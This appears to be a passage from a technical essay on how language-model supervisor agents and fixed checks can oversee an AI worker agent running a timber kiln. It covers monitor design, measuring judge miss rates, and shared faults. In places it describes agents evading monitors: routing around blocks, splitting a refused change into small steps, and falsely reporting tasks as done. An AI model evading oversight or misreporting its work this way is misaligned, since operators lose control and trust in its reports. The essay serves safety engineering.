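The monitor needs the vent position and two numbers. But the rule has a hole in it. The worker agent can raise the heat while the vents are open and close them one step later. Both steps pass, and the kiln ends up in the condition that the rule was supposed to prevent. It works better to describe the condition itself:

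ALWAYS: NOT (the vents are closed AND heat setting > 60%)

The software works out the state that each proposal would produce and refuses any step that would complete the forbidden combination. It must use a vent's measured position to decide whether the vent is closed, because a jammed vent can be shut while it is set to open. If a vent jams during a hot spell, there is no proposal to refuse, so the rule must also trigger an action, such as turning the heat down to 60%.

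Rules about time are harder to enforce, because a monitor that waits for the violation may act too late. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) give the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on. An alarm at the tenth minute leaves the robot no time to go back. They record many runs, sort the situations into a limited number of states, and count how often each state follows another. Their monitor uses those frequencies to calculate the probability that a run will stay safe, and intervenes before a violation occurs if the probability falls below a threshold.

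On household tasks, prompting the agent again after a warning cut unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks. The strictest setting, which halted the agent, cut unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. In driving scenarios, the monitor warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead without a false alarm. The calculation took about a tenth of a second or less.

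These are useful early warnings, but a forecast learned from past runs is weaker protection than a fixed rule, because records of a hundred ordinary kiln loads contain almost nothing about what happens after a vent jams. The owner could use the forecast to alert the control-room operator sooner and keep the 60% rule unchanged.

### Checking proposals against the plant's drawings

A rule does not help if a proposal names the wrong valve. Schall addresses this with the piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows how a plant's vessels, pipes, valves and sensors connect. His design, Autonomous Action Execution, has four layers. The language model works only in the Monitor layer, which observes the plant but cannot act on it. Software first combines the control system's readings, recent measurements, the diagram and the operating procedures into one text, which the model uses to make a proposal.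 Verification and Execution agents, which are deterministic, make the safety-critical decisions.

The software treats the diagram as a network and traces the proposal through it. It checks four things:

- **Does the equipment exist?** "Open vent 7" fails in a kiln with six vents.
- **Can anything actuate it?** A command to set a thermometer to 60 °C fails, because a thermometer only measures.
- **Does the proposal fit the equipment's fail state?** This is the position that a valve, for example, takes when it loses power.
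- **What does it affect downstream?** Shutting a steam valve may starve a second kiln on the same pipe.

A separate list for each scenario names actions that are forbidden outright.

Schall tested the design on five synthetic scenarios. Three came from the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant commonly used as a benchmark since 1993, and the other two involved a reactor and a dryer. The models proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of runs, but the checks caught every invalid proposal of the types they covered. They also caught all 43 faulty proposals that Schall wrote to test them.

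This is good evidence that fixed checks can contain a very unreliable model, as long as someone has written a check for the kind of mistake it makes. The perfect score covers only structural errors and actions on the forbidden lists, so it mainly shows that the software applies its rules correctly. It gives little idea of how many dangerous proposals the rules leave out, and 43 trials are too few to establish much about a failure rate. The score also doesn't measure whether good proposals get through, and software that refused everything would have caught all 43 bad ones too. The checks are also only as accurate as the drawing. If a maintenance crew has removed a valve and nobody has updated the drawing, a command to that valve still passes.

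Unlike Schall's model, which never approves anything, a supervisor agent approves proposals. The two approaches are compatible if the agent's approval is necessary but not sufficient, so that a proposal to add heat must also pass the fixed checks.

### What the model may touch

Other designs set different limits on what the model can do. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to help write the safety rules for a robot that works near people. *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory* (Nogueira and Skogestad, 2026) has models manage the ventilation of a dairy barn. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes the software behind the agents at the Advanced Light Source. The table orders the designs roughly by how much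 the model can do.

| Design | The model's part | What stands between it and the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Drafts rules before the robot runs | Engineers verify the rules, and fixed code applies them |
| Schall | Observes and proposes | Diagram checks and lists of forbidden actions |
| *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* | Proposes heater power or recovery steps | Simulation, rule-based checks and retries |
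| Nogueira and Skogestad | Operates one control loop per model | Fixed priorities between conflicting loops |
| Hellert and colleagues | Plans experiments and writes scripts that change settings | Limits on each channel, and an operator's approval |

In the robot system, the model reads a machine-safety standard, ISO 13849, and extracts the quantities for a rule about distance:

distance to the person ≥ top speed × signal delay + braking margin

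The braking margin is 1.5 times the robot's longest braking distance. If robot and person can approach each other at 2 metres a second, the signal takes 0.1 seconds and the robot needs up to 0.2 metres to brake, the minimum distance is 2 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5 metres. The robot stops if they get any closer. The advantage of such a rule is that engineers can check it once, before anyone relies on it, while a supervisor agent produces a new judgement every time. A kiln owner could use a model in the same way to draft rules from the manufacturer's manual. But the robot's distance measurement comes from a neural network that processes camera images, so the fixed rule still depends on an uncertain input.

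The dairy barn uses selectors, an old device from process control. When two control loops send different requests to the same fan, a selector takes the higher or the lower one. Nogueira and Skogestad ran a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, every five minutes through a four-day scenario, and the selectors settled each conflict regardless of what the models produced. They also tried a version in which Anthropic's Claude coordinates the loops, but there the guarantee holds only if fixed rules determine the final output. Selectors also can't correct a shared mistake, because if two kiln agents both request too much heat, the lower request is still too much.

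Simulating a proposal tests its consequences, which a limit on settings cannot do, but the test cannot account for faults missing from the simulation, such as a jammed kiln vent. If a proposal is rejected, whether retries succeed also depends on the LLM. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* tested whether models could find a permitted route from a fault back to normal operation. GPT-4o always succeeded within five retries. A small Llama model succeeded in 30% of the largest cases, and it often repeated a route that the checker had just rejected.

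Osprey gives the model the widest scope to act. In the published demonstration, a user asked in a few sentences for an experiment on the accelerator's adjustable magnets. The system found the right control channels, wrote the scripts, moved each magnet through 30 positions in both directions and plotted the beam size. Preparation took minutes instead of the hours an expert would have needed. Osprey writes out the whole plan before it calls any tool, so a reviewer can spot a bad sequence even if each step looks harmless on its own.

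At the Advanced Light Source, an operator must approve everything that changes a machine setting. The Osprey software makes approval optional, however, and a user can change how much approval it requires by typing a short command during a session. This is convenient for research, but a kiln owner should want any such switch out of reach of both the agents and the shift crew. The owner should also ask how well a tired operator reads a script before approving it.

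### What fixed checks miss

Any range of settings wide enough to be useful includes some that are wrong in a given situation. A temperature that suits thin pine boards may crack thick oak. If the crew loads oak but leaves the pine schedule in place, every proposal can pass every check and still crack the wood. The leaking drum in the OperAItor simulations was a similar case, because the command that drained it faster was legal and within range.

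A second gap is that steps which are each allowed can be harmful in sequence. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that the guarantees of runtime monitors cover only single steps or short stretches. In one of those studies, on agents that carry out transactions, the monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings because they found other unsafe routes. That study was not done in a factory, and the review gives seven of its nine main conclusions the lowest grade of certainty, so the figures can't be applied precisely to kilns. A similar failure is easy to imagine there, though. After the software refuses a rise of 10 °C, the worker agent might propose 2 °C five times. A cap on the total change per hour would prevent this. Telling the worker agent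 why a proposal failed helps it correct honest errors but also helps it find gaps in the rules, so the software should alert the operator when it repeatedly refuses proposals with the same aim.

The rules can also be wrong. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning, so the engineers' review in the robot system is essential. Rules that engineers write themselves need testing too. If the kiln has to warm each new load at high heat with the vents shut, the 60% rule would stall every start, and the crew would soon ask someone to switch the rule off.

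Supporters of supervisor agents can reply that these gaps are the reason for having one. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) makes a similar case for factory control. Conventional schedulers handle fixed sequences reliably, but programmers have to anticipate and code for every recoverable condition. A language model can compare expected and actual results and find a way around a failure nobody planned for. At the kiln, a supervisor agent might read in the shift log that the load is thick oak and one vent is sticking, and refuse a setting that every rule allows.

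This argument supports adding a supervisor agent to the fixed checks, but not removing any of them. In *VerAct*, Nguyen found that performance fell by 41% when language models verified their own actions. Confusion about time accounted for 63% of the problems and arithmetic for 34%. With separate symbolic checks, agents broke none of the written constraints in 28,080 episodes and succeeded in 80% of those episodes. A supervisor agent that reviews another agent's work may do better than a model that reviews its own. But deterministic checks handle time and arithmetic well, so it makes sense to leave those to ordinary software and use the supervisor agent to judge context.

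That division makes the supervisor agent's job harder, and the accident calculation has to reflect it. In the kiln with fixed limits but no backup controller, the limits stop 73 of every 100 unsafe proposals. The supervisor agent alone would have caught 90. If those 90 include all 73 that the limits stop, the agent now reviews only the other 27 and misses 10 of them, a miss rate of 37%. The accident rate is then 3.65 × 0.27 × 0.37 × 0.01, or about 0.00365 a year. That is one accident in 274 years, the same as before the owner added the limits. The real overlap would probably be less complete. To calculate the combined protection, the owner needs the supervisor agent's miss rate on the proposals that the fixed checks let through.

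## Measuring how often the supervisor is wrong

The kiln's 10% miss rate has so far been an assumption. To measure it, the plant owner needs a set of proposals with known correct verdicts. The owner also has to choose which errors to count, because accuracy is nearly useless when dangerous proposals are rare.

### The four outcomes of a verdict

A proposal is either safe or unsafe, and the supervisor agent either approves it or stops it, by blocking or escalating. The table shows how many times each of the four combinations would occur at the kiln in a year. The numbers are illustrative, as before: 36,500 proposals a year, 1 in 10,000 of them unsafe, and a miss rate of 10%. The false-alarm rate is 1%.

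| | Approved | Blocked or escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe proposals | 0.365 misses | 3.285 correct blocks | 3.65 |
| Safe proposals | 36,131 correct approvals | 365 false alarms | 36,496 |

Each error measure divides by a different total:

- miss rate = misses ÷ all unsafe proposals = 0.365 ÷ 3.65 = 10%
- false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ all safe proposals = 365 ÷ 36,496 = 1%
- share of blocks that are justified = correct blocks ÷ all blocks = 3.285 ÷ 368 = 0.9%

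This supervisor agent catches nine in ten unsafe proposals, but more than 99 in 100 of its blocks are wrong. This is because the base rate, the share of all proposals that are unsafe, is very low. The agent wrongly blocks 1% of 36,496 safe proposals, or about 365, and correctly blocks 90% of 3.65 unsafe ones, or about 3.3. For half of its blocks to be correct, it could wrongly block only one safe proposal in about 11,000.

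Better protection ahead of the supervisor agent lowers the share of its blocks that are correct. If fixed limits first stop 73% of the unsafe proposals and the supervisor agent misses 37% of the rest, it makes 0.62 correct blocks a year and the same 365 false ones, so about one block in 590 is correct.

Refusing a heat cut that the kiln needs adds only 1 to the 365 in the table, the same as a harmless delay, so the owner should count such refusals separately.

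### Accuracy and agreement

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor basis for choosing a supervisor when few proposals should be rejected. The kiln's supervisor agent scores 99.0%. A program that approved every proposal would score 99.99%, because only 3.65 proposals a year should be rejected, but its miss rate would be 100%.

Most research on this problem concerns LLM judges, language models that grade another model's work, usually after it is finished. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, note that developers almost always report how often a judge agrees with people rather than what share of real defects it catches. Agreement has the same weakness as accuracy. Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 randomly chosen proposals from the kiln, and the supervisor agent agrees with 990 of the labels. Nine in ten samples of that size would contain no unsafe proposals,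 so the 99% agreement usually wouldn't measure how often the supervisor misses one.

Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Measured against the true labels, the kiln's supervisor agent has a kappa of about 0.017, which is low enough to show that something is wrong. But if the agent caught every unsafe proposal and kept the same false alarms, its kappa would rise only to 0.019. There are so many false alarms that the improvement the owner cares about most barely changes kappa, so there is no good substitute for reporting the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

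### Where the right verdicts come from

Measuring both rates requires ground truth, meaning a label for each proposal recording whether it was safe. These labels usually come from one of four sources, all of which can be wrong.

In a simulation, software can carry out every proposal, including those a supervisor agent would have blocked, and record the outcome. But a label based only on the final state can miss errors the agent made along the way. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined runs on τ-bench, a customer-service simulation that checks whether the database ends up correct. Depending on the model and the type of task, between 27% and 78% of the runs counted as successes had broken a rule or misinformed the customer. Another language model made most of those judgements, so the range is rough, but even 27% is a large share of runs to mislabel.

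The judge and the simulator may also be measuring different things. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol grade τ-bench conversations by two older agents. By the database check, GPT-4o did 9 points worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the retail tasks, but GPT-6 Sol rated GPT-4o almost 18 points better. The written policy prohibited agents from using a tool and answering the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation. The database check ignores the rule, but GPT-6 Sol cited it in nearly a third of its rejections of Claude conversations that had passed that check. Before measuring anything, the kiln's owner likewise has to decide whether approving a setting counts as a miss if it breaks the operating rules but would not have harmed the load.

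Seeded faults give cleaner labels. An engineer takes a proposal known to be safe, changes one thing to make it dangerous, such as closing the vents in the recorded readings, and checks whether the verdict changes. This is the most practical way to get hundreds of unsafe proposals for a kiln that otherwise produces fewer than four a year. But people seed only the faults they can think of. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, seeded faults into scripted customer-service runs and then had a real model do the same job 60 times. An automatic checker flagged 13 of these runs, and in all 13 the model had stopped too early. The judge had caught 44 of 50 seeded early stops but caught only 6 of these 13. Thirteen cases from a single model can't establish a general rate, but a miss rate measured on seeded faults may well be too low.

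Expert review can catch problems that no simulator models, but experts also overlook things. Two people independently labelled 80 conversations for Zhang and colleagues. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. They agreed on 90% of the conversations (kappa 0.61). In seven of the eight disagreements, one reviewer had missed a genuine defect. If kiln engineers overlook the same subtle dangers as the supervisor agent, the agent's measured miss rate will be too low.

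The remaining evidence is what happens in the plant. A cracked load or a trip is hard evidence, but it comes late, and it may be impossible to trace cracked boards to one setting among several hundred. Nobody finds out what a blocked proposal would have done, so plant records can reveal some misses but hardly any false alarms. At the kiln's assumed rates, the supervisor agent approves an unsafe proposal only about once in three years, too rarely to learn much from.

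The owner can estimate the two error rates from different tests, using seeded faults and simulated emergencies for the miss rate and ordinary recorded proposals that engineers have reviewed for the false-alarm rate. Neither rate depends on how common unsafe proposals are in the test, as long as the unsafe ones resemble those that the kiln's worker agent will make. The share of blocks that are justified does depend on how common unsafe proposals are, so the owner must calculate it using the plant's own rate of unsafe proposals and never take it directly from a test set that is half faults.

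### What studies of LLM judges have found

None of the published studies below took place in an industrial plant. Their agents took food orders, handled refunds and managed personal apps, and their judges mostly graded finished work. The percentages they report don't apply to a plant, but some of the causes of error could.

Zhang and colleagues studied an ordering agent for a coffee brand in Singapore. A program generated conversations with five to nine customer turns, an LLM judge scored each one, and a gate gave the final pass or fail. People then read the full transcripts. In one batch they found 9 recurring defect patterns, 2 of which the gate had caught. In another batch of 100 conversations they confirmed 23 defects, and the gate had caught none.

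The judge flagged more problems than the gate's record suggests. In 125 of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug. Most of the notes concerned the contents of the cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. But the judge's scoring sheet had only three headings: the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation. It filed 113 of the 114 notes about carts and confirmations under brand voice. It also used that heading when a customer with dairy in the cart mentioned a dairy allergy and then asked to confirm the order anyway. The choice of heading didn't affect the outcome because the developers had never connected the scores to the gate, which failed a conversation only if the software crashed, returned nothing or broke a hard-coded rule.

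So the 0 out of 23 mostly reflects a gate that didn't work. It doesn't show how well the judge would have done with a working gate, and neither do the judge's notes, because nobody checked each one against human review. The judge wrote notes on 57% of conversations, while careful readers of a similar sample found defects in 11% to 19%, so it was probably raising many false alarms. A kiln supervisor agent might write that a vent looks jammed and still return "approve", or return "escalate" to a queue that no software reads. The test should therefore count a proposal as stopped only if the heat and vent settings did not change.

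In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied false success, where an agent reports that it has finished a task but the database shows that it hasn't. The main data were 9,876 customer-service runs on tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, by agents from eight model families. Of the 1,730 failures, 616 were false successes. Advani asked five models to judge a sample of runs, using five different prompts, and also gave three of the models the full task specification.

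The measure was AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge scored above 0.65, while simple classifiers that count words and word pairs reached about 0.83 on tasks they had not seen in training. On a second benchmark of personal apps, where the judges saw only a list of software calls, the best judge scored 0.54 and a classifier scored 0.95. Extra instructions didn't reliably help there. A hint that an agent cannot complete a change by only reading data raised GPT-4o's score but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

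Advani also reports that if each method may flag 10% of the runs, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge, and the reason is again the base rate. Three of the published figures are enough to work it out:

base rate = share of flags that are right × share of runs flagged ÷ share of faults found

For the classifier, this gives a false-success rate of 0.50 × 0.10 ÷ 0.72, or 7%, which matches the full collection. For the judge, it gives 0.58 × 0.10 ÷ 0.13, or about 45%, which matches the smaller, balanced sample Advani used for the judges. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of the false successes. The gap in AUROC is more trustworthy because AUROC does not depend on the base rate. The judges still performed poorly, though all five are well behind the best models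 of late 2026.

The classifiers aren't an easy replacement. Half of their flags were false alarms even at a base rate of 7%. Those trained on airline tasks did much worse on retail tasks, and vice versa. Advani found that 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind recovered most of the lost performance, but the kiln would take about 14 years to produce 50 unsafe proposals.

Advani attributes the judges' failure to treating confident language as evidence. All three judges that Advani checked for this rated runs with phrases such as "successfully updated" as more complete, whatever the database showed. This would be worrying for a supervisor agent that reads the worker agent's reason for every proposal. But in a randomised test, Li showed judges software fixes with and without the coding agent's own closing message. The message had no detectable effect on the share of bad fixes they accepted,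 which changed by between −1.5 and +0.6 percentage points. Perhaps judges can check a fix more directly than a conversation. The kiln's owner can run the same experiment by giving the supervisor agent each test proposal twice, once with the worker agent's reason and once without it.

Mohammadi's study shows that a catch rate can be meaningless without the false-alarm rate. The test set had 100 correct customer-service runs and 300 copies, each with a single fault of one of six types. Four of the types left the final reply to the customer unchanged, for example when the agent issued a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible. A judge that saw only the request and the reply still flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type. It could not have detected the faults, because it read exactly the same text in the correct runs and flagged the same share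 of them.

The remedy is to pair each fault with the correct run it came from and subtract:

paired discrimination = share of faults flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

This judge scored zero on those four types. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its miss rate was 1%, but it could not tell good runs from bad.

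The step-checking judge also missed most faults of one of the two remaining types, in which the agent did everything correctly and then added a false promise to its reply. The judge caught one such sentence, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times, but caught the other three sentences in only 1 of 42 cases. An average over all fault types would have hidden this. The kiln's owner should report the miss rate separately for each kind of danger, such as excess heat, closed vents, a change that comes too late or a reading that contradicts the rest.

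Mohammadi's example of base rates also shows how much the share of justified blocks depends on the false-alarm rate. Finding no false alarms in 100 correct runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, all flags would be right at a false-alarm rate of zero, but only 55% at a rate of 3.6%. At the kiln, where unsafe proposals are 500 times rarer than faulty runs in this example, a rate of 3.6% would mean more than 1,300 false alarms a year.

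### Correcting a count of blocks

Once the owner knows both error rates, the number of blocks can help to estimate how many proposals are really unsafe. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem:

true share unsafe = (share stopped − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the kiln gets a new and badly tuned worker agent, and the supervisor agent blocks 50 of its first 1,000 proposals. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%, the estimated share of unsafe proposals is (0.05 − 0.01) ÷ (1 − 0.10 − 0.01), or about 4.5%, which is about 45 proposals. The supervisor agent caught about 40 of them and approved about 5, and the other 10 blocks were false alarms.

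The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. Zhang and colleagues apply it to a gate that flags 10% of conversations and catches 20% of the defective ones. If the gate never raises a false alarm, the corrected estimate is that half of all conversations are defective. If it wrongly flags 5% of non-defective conversations, the estimate drops to a third.

The formula fails completely when the gate flags nothing, because the share stopped is then zero and the result is zero or negative however many defects there are. This happened in the batch with 23 confirmed defects. If a supervisor agent has blocked nothing all month, the worker agent may be very good or the supervisor may be disconnected, and it is impossible to tell which from the supervisor's own record.

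A similar failure occurs when unsafe proposals are rare, as they are when the kiln is running normally. The supervisor agent stops 1.009% of all proposals, and its false-alarm rate on safe proposals is 1%, so the estimate depends on a difference of 0.009 percentage points. If the owner had measured the false-alarm rate as 0.9% instead of 1%, the formula would give twelve times the true number of unsafe proposals. A measurement of 1.1% would give a negative number. No realistic test can measure the false-alarm rate that precisely, so in normal operation the owner can learn almost nothing from the number of blocks about how dangerous the worker agent is.

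The denominator of the formula is the Youden index, which is the share of unsafe proposals stopped minus the share of safe ones stopped. For the kiln, it is 0.89. If the index is close to zero, the supervisor agent can barely tell safe proposals from unsafe ones, and dividing by a number that small magnifies every other error.

### When the worker agent changes

The correction also assumes that the error rates still apply. Li tested whether error rates hold when a supervisor agent keeps the same model, prompt and settings. The test used 35 versions of a coding agent, all built on the same simple software but mostly running different language models. Each version had tried to fix the same 250 real software problems, and automated tests showed which fixes worked. Three judges, GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, read each problem and proposed fix and decided whether the fix was good.

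The judges' error rates depended heavily on which agent they were judging. GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the median agent's failed fixes, but its rate ranged from 2% to 69% across agents. Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate ranged from 7.5% to 95%. The judges accepted a larger share of failures from more capable agents, even when Li compared failures on the same problem. Better agents seem to make mistakes that look more like correct work.

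The tests may have wrongly rejected some of those failed fixes. Li had another model review a sample, and it disputed the test result for 23% of the failed fixes that most judges had accepted. Adjusting for this lowered GPT-6 Sol's average false acceptance only from 37% to 34% and left the link with capability almost unchanged. This check isn't conclusive, because the reviewer could make the same mistakes as the judges. The link with capability also appeared in a follow-up with eight versions of a different coding agent on the same problems.

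Li then tested the effect of a developer correcting the judge with error rates from the previous version, using 20 pairs of successive versions and three judges, for 60 cases in total. Without correction, the judges' estimates of the difference between the old and new versions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points and made the estimate less accurate in 59 of the 60 cases.

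The Youden index explains most of this. Suppose the judge's acceptance rate for the new version's work is 5 percentage points higher than the old error rates predict, only because the judge now makes different mistakes. The correction treats those 5 points as real improvement and divides them by the old Youden index. In Li's data the median index was between 0.19 and 0.38, depending on the judge. At 0.25, the 5 points become 20. Ordinary measurement noise grows in the same way, but it was the smaller part of the problem. Li also simulated, in two ways, judges that treated every agent alike. The correction multiplied their error by about 1.5 and 1.7 on average, but it multiplied the real judges' error by 5.2, more than in any single simulation. The size of the increase also depends on the judge. On the subset of cases that Claude Opus 5.5 judged before an outage stopped it, the correction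 raised its error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from theory. It derives the size of the error a shared correction leaves for any given agent, and shows that this error can arise even when the agent's identity is hidden from the judge. It is enough that agents produce different kinds of work and that the judge grades some kinds more accurately than others. In a partly simulated test with four agents, the shared correction gave a success rate for one agent that was off by 24.5 percentage points, and it never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts.

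An upgrade to the worker agent can therefore make the kiln more dangerous even if the new version makes fewer unsafe proposals. Suppose it makes half as many, but they are more plausible and the supervisor agent misses 30% of them instead of 10%. The number that reach the controllers rises from 0.365 a year to 1.825 × 0.30, or about 0.55. With the same trip, that is one accident in about 183 years instead of 274. An owner who kept using the old miss rate would expect one in 548 years.

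Many monitoring tools would not detect that a supervisor agent has trouble judging a new worker agent. They regularly give the supervisor agent the same set of labelled examples and raise an alarm if its verdicts change. This is a good test of whether a provider has altered the supervisor agent's model, but it misses trouble with the new worker agent because the examples come from the old one.

Li recommends auditing a random sample of the current agent's work, as do Ameur and colleagues. The auditor fixes each item's chance of selection in advance, then weights each label by the inverse of that chance. Ameur and colleagues kept the bias below 0.3 percentage points this way. The judge's verdicts can make such an audit slightly more precise. With 80 audited tasks, they narrowed Li's margin of error by about 5%.

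A plain random audit would find too few missed dangers at the kiln, though. If engineers checked a tenth of all approvals, about 3,600 a year, they would find a missed danger once in 27 years. They can audit the riskier approvals more heavily, for instance by checking every approval of more heat with the vents nearly closed and 1% of the rest, counting each label from that 1% as 100. Even so, only about one miss occurs every three years. To measure the miss rate, the owner has to simulate dangerous situations. The owner runs the new worker agent in a simulated kiln with jammed vents and overheated loads, engineers label its proposals, and the supervisor agent reviews them. Engineers can then use the audit of live approvals to check whether the simulated proposals resemble the real ones.

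### Guessing or escalating

A supervisor agent can abstain from a decision, which in a plant means escalating it to the control-room operator. Suppose the kiln's supervisor agent has grounds for doubt about 2% of proposals, or 730 a year, and these include 2 of the year's 3.65 unsafe proposals. Both would get through if the agent approved all 730, whereas the operator would see both if the agent escalated them, along with 728 safe ones, at a rate of two proposals a day.

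Under the definitions so far, a supervisor agent that escalated everything would have a miss rate of zero and a false-alarm rate of 100%. Escalating a danger also stops it only if the operator makes the right decision. The owner should therefore count escalations separately from blocks.

Whether a model expresses doubt depends partly on how developers score it. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, argued that tests which reward correct answers and don't penalise wrong ones encourage guessing. Its own test of factual knowledge penalises wrong answers. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining, as a share of the questions it doesn't get right. When the company introduced the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one to a difficult question. According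 to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest overall score in late 2026, but that was only 54 on a scale from −100 to +100.

Results on this test are a weak basis for choosing a supervisor agent. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* describes it as a test of factual recall, with questions generated by a language model from published sources. Recognising that a proposed heat setting is doubtful is a different skill from knowing when one has forgotten a fact. The current version asks each of its 3,000 questions only once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The test also has no penalty for declining, so a model that refused every question would have a perfect hallucination rate, whereas each needless escalation at the kiln takes up some of the operator's attention.

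Developers' own figures can be even harder to interpret. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% by the end of the afternoon. The same revision lowered the previous model's rate from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate. A plant owner can't tell from either Astra figure how the model would behave as a reviewer.

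Escalation also needs a trigger, and a model's own confidence may not be a good one. In one of Mohammadi's test runs, the agent told a customer that it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge went through all the steps, found no fault and gave its confidence as 0.92. Asking the same model several times doesn't reliably expose such errors either. In Mohammadi's test, a majority vote of three answers missed 42 of the 50 false promises, and in 32 of those cases none of the three answers had raised a flag. Flagging a run if any of the three answers did would have raised the share caught from 16% to 36%, but it would also have raised false alarms from 1% to 2% of correct runs. At the kiln, that increase would mean another 365 false alarms a year.

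Ordinary software can catch some doubtful cases even when the model doesn't flag them. It can escalate a proposal whenever a moisture reading is missing or out of date, or when a vent's measured position differs from its setting. Before switching on any of these rules, the owner can count how often each would have fired on last year's records.

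## Faults that the worker, the supervisor and the trip share

Multiplying the failure rates of the kiln's protections gives the right accident rate only if the protections fail for unrelated reasons. In a common-cause failure, one fault defeats several of them at once. For example, the worker agent, the supervisor agent and the trip might all rely on one thermometer that has drifted and reads 25 °C low. When the air is at 85 °C, the worker agent receives a reading of 60 °C and asks for more heat, and the supervisor agent receives the same reading and approves. The trip should cut the heat at 90 °C, but it won't act until the air reaches 115 °C. All three respond correctly to the reading they get, so testing each one separately would reveal no fault.

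### What one shared thermometer costs

The kiln's worker agent makes 3.65 unsafe proposals a year (illustrative, like all the kiln's numbers). Suppose 5% of them come from the drifting thermometer, so neither the supervisor agent nor the trip stops them. For the other 95%, the supervisor agent still misses one in ten and the trip still fails once in 100 demands.

- Accidents from the shared thermometer: 3.65 × 0.05 = 0.1825 a year
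- Accidents from everything else: 3.65 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.0035 a year

The thermometer alone causes one accident in about five and a half years, about 180 times the target rate of one in 1,000 years. Improving the individual layers barely reduces the accident rate. If the supervisor agent missed 1% of unsafe proposals instead of 10%, the total accident rate would fall by less than 2%. The backup controller wouldn't help if its switching rule used the same thermometer. With this arrangement, the kiln could meet its target only if the thermometer caused fewer than one in 3,650 unsafe proposals.

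Engineers usually describe shared faults with the beta factor, which the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s:

β = dangerous failures that defeat all the redundant devices ÷ all dangerous failures of one device

Two identical trips, each with a PFD of 0.01, would both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of demands if they were independent. With a β of 5%, shared faults disable both in 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 of demands, and coincidental independent failures add about 0.0001. The pair therefore fails about six times as often as two independent trips would. A third identical trip would barely help, because shared faults would still disable all three in 0.0005 of demands.

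Part 6 of IEC 61508 has a scoring method for estimating β from factors like how far apart the devices are, how much their designs differ and how the plant maintains them. For sensors, it gives values between 1% and 10%. The method is for hardware, so it doesn't give a value for two language models that read the same prompt. The kiln's 5% isn't strictly a beta factor, because it is a share of unsafe proposals and covers three different kinds of layer, but it has the same effect on the calculation.

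### A drifting sensor in a simulated kiln

In the RISE trial, which came close to this case, no tested model noticed a drifting moisture sensor. According to the Swedish news site etn.se, the AI agents monitored a timber kiln in a simulated sawmill and could diagnose faults and request actions within preset limits. The wrong readings led to damaged timber, and no alarm went off.

The article doesn't name the models or give the number of runs, and it mentions no separate supervisor agent. The trial belongs to OTTO, a RISE-led project on connecting industrial control systems to modern IT. Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026), the funding agency's page on the project, gives a budget of SEK 11.8 million and an end date of April 2029, but no trial results. The trial shows that this failure can happen to several models, but not how often it happens or whether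 they included the best models of late 2026.

The invented kiln's trip would not have saved the timber either, even with its own perfect thermometer, because it measures only temperature, and boards can dry too far at a normal temperature.

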